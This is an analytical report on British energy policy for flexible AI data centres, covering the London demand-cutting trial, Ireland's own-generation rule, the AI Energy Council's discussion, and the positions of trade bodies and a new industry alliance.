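An order to cut demand also cannot stop large electronic loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, from reducing their demand unexpectedly during a voltage disturbance. Mughees and colleagues list 26 such events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025, each with a drop of more than 100 MW. Some loads lost 17% of their demand and others up to 95%. A British backstop would need to come with technical standards that keep data centres connected during brief faults. Otherwise, the demand NESO was planning to reduce could already be gone.

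Texas, unlike Britain, has no capacity market. It relies on very high prices during shortages to attract generation and encourage customers to cut back. Britain already agrees payments for availability years ahead through its Capacity Market, so Ofgem could build on that instead of creating a new emergency service.

### Ireland: bring your own power

Ireland has taken a stricter approach because data centres used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, compared with about 3% in Britain. In 2021 the Irish regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told network companies to consider whether a proposed data centre was in a constrained area, could generate its own power and could reduce its demand on request. The grid operator then said it did not expect to connect more data centres around Dublin until 2028.

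The regulator's current policy, published in December 2025, lets new data centres connect if they provide generation or storage to match the capacity they request. The equipment can be on site or nearby, and it must take part in the electricity market. Data centres must also meet 80% of their annual demand from additional renewable projects in Ireland, but they have several years to reach that level.

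A 100 MW data centre would therefore need about 100 MW of its own generation or storage. Software that could cut its demand by 40%, as in the London trial, would not be enough. The operator would not have to slow any computing jobs, but it would have to pay for power equipment that might rarely run. If that equipment burned gas, it could also add to emissions.

The policy is too recent to show how many data centres will accept these terms. The earlier rules are more instructive for Britain, because willingness to be flexible did not secure data centres a connection in Dublin while the local network was full. Ireland has some experience of data centres selling services to the grid. Energy Systems Catapult reports that a Microsoft site in Dublin uses its batteries to provide fast response.

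The Irish requirement would protect Britain's national supply, but it would be expensive for sites that need to cut only 40 MW after a rare local fault. It would also push more developers towards gas, when Ofgem is already studying the rise in gas connection requests. Data centres account for a smaller share of electricity demand in Britain than in Ireland, so Britain has more time to try paid services, although 6 GW of new AI sites would quickly narrow the gap.

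## How did grid bodies, government and industry respond?

Nearly all the public praise for the London trial came from the organisations that ran it. NESO, Ofgem and ministers do not appear to have commented on it, nor do the Scottish transmission companies or distribution companies outside National Grid. Government and industry have said far more about flexible data centres in general, but most of those positions are not based on the London results.

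### What the partners claimed

Steve Smith, president of National Grid Partners, made the strongest claim, saying in National Grid's March press release that the trial had shown that data centres can be "connected and managed without major new network capacity". He added that the approach would let National Grid connect large new demand more quickly and help lower network charges over time.

National Grid Partners, National Grid's investment arm, has invested in Emerald AI. The release has no quote from NGET, whose planners would have to rely on the cuts in data centre demand.

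The trial does not support so broad a claim. National Grid announced that it planned to use a data centre already connected to the grid, so the tests could not show whether flexibility gets a site connected sooner. A site that can cut its demand by 40% still needs network capacity for the other 60%, and at a full substation that means new equipment. NGET itself wants more capacity. At an industry forum in August, its speaker, Niki Kesharaju, called for network companies to build regional capacity hubs ahead of demand, according to minutes from REA (2026).

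NVIDIA's head of sustainability, Josh Parker, said the trial "proves" that data centres using the company's chips can support the grid and reduce the need for costly upgrades. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said the same approach would work at much larger sites. EPRI's David Porter was more modest. He said EPRI learns more about running flexible data centres from each demonstration and that field tests should speed up adoption.

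Nebius was the most cautious. Its head of sustainability, Daria Mukhortova, said only that such trials "indicate how AI might operate more flexibly as part of the grid", and did not mention faster connections, lower network charges or avoided upgrades. Nebius may have promised less because it rents out computing power and would have to explain any slowdown to its customers.

### Comment from outside the partnership

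The trade press mostly repeated the partners' account. Data Centre Review's *Flexibility trial could see data centres given faster grid connections* (2026) said the trial showed that data centres could adjust their energy use "without impacting" their workloads. The partners made a narrower claim, that critical jobs ran as normal while some lower-priority jobs slowed down. Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management* was more cautious. It said AI could moderate the growing demand of the data centres that run it, "partially at least".

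The most detailed outside comment is in the Green Software Foundation's *Data Centers as Flexible Grid Participants* (2026), a response to Ofgem's connection reforms dated 10 March. The foundation, which develops standards for measuring software's carbon emissions, calls the London trial the most directly relevant demonstration for UK policy, partly because it took place "with GB's system operator". This is wrong, because the system operator responsible for balancing the grid is NESO, which was not a partner in the trial.

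The foundation is more sceptical about pilots in general. It argues that they tend to use the jobs that are easiest to delay, so they probably show the best case. It also suspects that companies publish their successes more readily than their failures. Most demonstrations have lasted hours or days, and few systems have a record of sustained commercial use. The foundation wants stronger evidence before flexibility becomes a condition of connection.

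These criticisms fit the London trial well, because it lasted five days and its published job lists contain no live services. No independent engineer or academic seems to have published a detailed assessment of the London measurements. Ofgem's innovation scheme paid for National Grid's membership of the research programme behind the trial, but Ofgem does not appear to have endorsed the results.

### The AI Energy Council meeting

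The AI Energy Council discussed data centre flexibility on 13 April 2026, the month after the London results came out. AI minister Kanishka Narayan and energy minister Michael Shanks chaired the meeting. The heads of Ofgem and NGET attended, along with NESO's chief engineer and representatives of Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the data centre company Equinix. Emerald AI, NVIDIA, Nebius and EPRI are not on the attendance list, and the minutes contain no reference to the trial.

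Officials from DESNZ presented three options that the government was exploring:

- curtailment when the whole system is under stress
- non-firm connections, with the conditions for cuts agreed in advance
- voluntary flexibility services, which would give data centres extra income

The officials said each option would need clear limits and would have to keep data centres attractive to investors. They also said the work was at an early stage.

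NESO again raised no objection to 6 GW of data centres, which it called manageable, but developers already have larger plans. In NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), developers reported that they had secured financial commitment for 71 data centre projects totalling 21.6 GW. Even half of that capacity would be almost 11 GW. NESO warns that the survey shows what developers intend and does not confirm what they can deliver.

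According to the AI Energy Council's minutes, attendees were open in principle to voluntary flexibility and widely preferred it to the other options. They wanted arrangements to suit each site. Most remarks in the minutes are unattributed, so it is unclear whether an objection came from one company or several.

One objection concerned cloud contracts, which usually include a service level agreement promising that the service will be available for a certain share of the time or perform to a certain standard. Customers expect their systems to run day and night. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which presented at the meeting, asked whether operators could feasibly change these agreements. New contracts could offer a discount for slower service at certain times, but operators could not impose those terms on customers who had already signed.

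Attendees also worried about critical services. A cloud data centre may run a hospital's records alongside a shop's sales reports, and the operator may be unable to tell them apart. This is a problem for software like Emerald Conductor, which needs information about how urgent each job is. In the London trial, Emerald AI and Nebius chose the jobs, so there was no risk of slowing a vital service mislabelled as low priority. Clark and colleagues note that the government has treated data centres themselves as critical national infrastructure since September 2024.

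Non-firm connections drew the most criticism. Attendees said they could deter investment and make data centres rely on diesel generators. According to Energy UK's *response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026), most British data centres in development plan to use diesel or a vegetable oil substitute for backup, and environmental rules restrict these generators to fewer than 50 hours a year. If a site lost its whole grid supply for 200 hours, its generators could cover less than a quarter of that time.

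Several attendees warned that poorly designed incentives could send computing work and investment abroad, though the minutes include no figures or examples to support this. The risk is probably greatest for jobs such as AI training, which can run far from their users. These jobs are also the easiest to delay, so a badly designed scheme could drive away the most flexible customers first.

Part of the discussion was close to what the partners had tested in London. Attendees distinguished between switching a data centre off and reducing its demand gradually. They suggested that data centres could cut grid demand without interrupting services or burning diesel by adjusting the power of individual chips, or by using on-site batteries and solar panels. They also saw phased connections as useful. Some cautioned that flexibility should not replace investment in power stations that can run whenever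 needed.

At the end, ministers asked the group to separate genuine constraints from problems that better policy could solve. Some objections are easy to sort. A hospital system that cannot stop is a genuine constraint, but a lender's fear of unlimited cuts is a policy problem, because a contract can set a yearly limit. The split between urgent and flexible work is harder to classify, since it depends on what customers would accept at a given price.

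### What happened to the taskforce?

The Council asked DESNZ to work with a smaller group on incentives, barriers to investment and ways of adjusting demand. By June, Ofgem was planning to pursue this work through its Flex Technical Taskforce.

Ofgem wanted the taskforce to look for solutions for particular types of data centre and locations, including sites with their own generation. This matches the site-by-site approach the Council's attendees had favoured. A company training AI models and a landlord with dozens of tenants could then have different obligations. This could also correct a weakness in the debate, where people often apply one percentage to every data centre.

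The autumn report to the Council was meant to separate what data centres could do under existing policy from what would need reform. As of early December, neither the report nor the minutes of any later Council meeting appear to be public. The taskforce may have reported in private, because the Council's minutes can be slow to come out. The government last updated the April minutes on 19 June, more than two months after the meeting.

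Ofgem, the government and NESO had also promised an update in autumn on how to speed up demand connections while using flexibility to keep the system running safely, according to techUK.

The Demand Expert Group, which is separate and led by NESO, is working on technical requirements for large electricity users. Even if the taskforce finds that data centres can cut their demand on request, network companies will still need to know how the sites behave during a fault.

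### What do the trade bodies want?

techUK, REA, Energy UK and the Green Software Foundation all see a place for flexible data centres. They disagree about what a data centre should have to promise and what it should get in return.

In a statement published in February, before the trial results came out, techUK welcomed Ofgem's reforms but asked for more clarity and consultation on flexibility. It said the terms must reflect what data centres can do, how long they take to develop and how they operate. This position allows for flexible agreements but does not commit techUK's members to any particular cut in power use.

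REA is more enthusiastic. In July, REA (2026) called for faster and cheaper connections for data centres that commit to flexibility, and for changes to let them participate fully in grid-balancing markets. It also wants "flexibility-first" planning requirements for new data centres. Matt Parry, REA's head of power and flexibility, said that the technology already exists but the policy is missing.

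REA drew on evidence from National Grid Partners and NVIDIA, among others, so its support is not independent confirmation of the partners' claims. REA also does not address whether customers will accept slower jobs, and software that can slow jobs is of little use at a site where none will.

In April, Energy UK told Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee that the connection queue should have a fast track for data centres and other users that accept non-firm connections, adjust their demand or install batteries. Ofgem's current proposals do not include this. Energy UK also welcomed the government's decision to consider making a minimum level of flexibility a condition of connection.

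However, it fears that giving data centres priority could delay other customers and divert resources from connecting low-carbon power stations. This is consistent with its proposed fast track, which would reward flexibility from any user. Even so, a flexible data centre might be connected before a factory that could not interrupt its work.

Energy UK asked Ofgem to check whether non-firm and phased connections delay reinforcement that the network needs anyway. In the earlier substation example, a network company might feel less pressure to finish the third transformer once the data centre was running on non-firm terms. The factory would then wait longer for its firm connection.

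The Green Software Foundation proposes the most specific test of whether a project is viable. A developer would commit to cutting demand by 15% within 15 minutes and holding the cut for at least two hours. Developers that could show greater flexibility would get better terms. The foundation reasons that speculative developers are unlikely to have paid for the necessary software and measurement systems.

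The London cluster made much faster and deeper cuts than this, but a 15% cut would do little at a crowded substation. A 100 MW data centre would still draw 85 MW, well above the 60 MW of headroom in the example. The largest site that would fit is:

60 MW ÷ 0.85 = 71 MW

A speculative developer could also promise a 15% cut years before it had any equipment to test. In any case, Ofgem is not changing the readiness requirements for joining the queue.

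| Body | What flexible sites should get | Minimum requirement | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| techUK | Clearer terms that suit different sites | No figure | Rules that ignore how data centres operate |
| REA | Faster, cheaper connections and full access to markets | Planning rules that put flexibility first; no figure | Policy that fails to reward flexibility |
| Energy UK | Fast-track processing, also open to other users | Welcomes considering one | Delays for other customers and low-carbon power |
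| Green Software Foundation | Better terms for greater proven flexibility | 15% within 15 minutes, for at least two hours | Weak evidence and long-term dependence on gas |

Developers seem more willing to compromise than the Council's discussion suggests. In NESO's survey, developers of 81% of projects were open to a phased, non-firm or similar connection if it meant connecting sooner. The figure covers all kinds of demand project, and just over half of the responses were for data centres. It also combines phased connections, which don't require users to cut demand on request, with non-firm ones, which do.

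Many of these developers could not yet say how flexible their sites would be. Only 32% of the data centre projects had secured a customer for their computing capacity. A developer that doesn't know whether its customer will train models or run a chatbot is largely guessing when it promises to cut demand by 40%, unless the site has enough batteries to make the cut without slowing any computing jobs.

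### A new alliance and more money for Emerald AI

The technology companies have moved faster than the regulators. On 16 September, Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which campaigns for data centres to get faster connections in return for reducing their demand when the grid is under strain. *Google and Nvidia launch alliance for flexible data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists 18 launch partners, including National Grid, the AI company Anthropic and the energy companies RWE and Constellation. EPRI and Nebius are not on the list.

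The alliance would let a data centre choose how to deliver the promised result, whether by delaying jobs, using batteries or running its own generators. Many of its members sell products or services that data centres could use to do this. Fluence, for example, makes grid batteries, and Verrus designs data centres around them.

According to *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026), the alliance wants data centres to know, before they connect, when they must cut demand, how they must respond in an emergency and how they must behave during brief grid disturbances. It also wants standard technical requirements and data sharing, faster connections for customers whose commitments the grid operator can verify, and connection charges that reflect each site's real effect on the system.

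These principles cover obligations that the partners' British proposal left out, such as how a data centre must behave during a voltage dip. British regulators could borrow the idea of settling these obligations before a site connects.

But the alliance is mainly about the United States. Parker says it aims to speed up American AI infrastructure, and the launch announcement focuses on American connection rules. National Grid also owns electricity networks in New York and Massachusetts, so its membership does not show that it plans to offer new terms in Britain.

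Investors have also been enthusiastic. Emerald AI's $150 million funding round in August was six times the size of the one it had announced in March. The money should help the company develop its software and find customers, but investors are betting on its growth. The funding provides no new measurements of how well the software works, and it doesn't require any British network company to offer a better connection.

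### Has any British project adopted the approach?

No British data centre appears to have secured an earlier or larger connection by using Emerald AI's software or anything similar. The Dorman Point project on Teesside has agreed to start on non-firm terms, but there is no public sign that it will meet them by slowing its computing jobs.

Before the trial, National Grid and Emerald AI said they would work with customers to bring the technology to the "growing pipeline of UK data centres", according to Industrial News' *National Grid and Emerald AI*. The clearest sign of progress since then is Kesharaju's presentation to the August forum. Kesharaju described several ways in which NGET was trying to connect large customers sooner:

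- non-firm connections
- phased connections
- temporary connections to the distribution network while the customer waits for a transmission connection
- connections at higher voltages
- "flexibility-backed solutions", with Emerald AI as an example of the platforms on trial

The last item shows that NGET was still interested in the technology several months after the London tests. The minutes give no customer, site, capacity or start date, and the word "trialling" suggests that NGET was not yet offering it as a standard product.

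Kesharaju said regulators would need to accept the risks of non-firm and phased connections. Ofgem says its rules already let network companies adapt their offers to individual customers. If regulators and network companies wait for each other to act, developers will keep getting standard offers. A published agreement for one real site would help, because other developers could ask for the same terms.

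Kesharaju also described a "circular dependency" in which customers want to be certain of their power supply before they invest, while network companies want committed customers before they build. A flexible connection could break this circle by giving the customer some power early, but only if lenders considered that supply reliable enough for them to fund the site.

Axle Energy, another company at the forum, proposed that data centres get the flexibility from the surrounding area by paying for batteries and for adjustments to electric car charging and heat pumps. The data centre could then run at full speed while its neighbours' demand fell. According to REA's minutes, Axle said this could bring a connection forward by at least four years, depending on the location.

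That is the company's estimate for a service it is still developing. At the example substation, the data centre would need other customers to cut their demand by 40 MW if a transformer failed at peak. If each home battery could supply 5 kW, that would take 8,000 homes, all served by the same substation and with their batteries charged when the transformer failed. Axle could also install larger batteries, which would be easier to coordinate. Either option would avoid the most natural objection cloud companies raised to the London approach, that their customers would have to accept slower computing.
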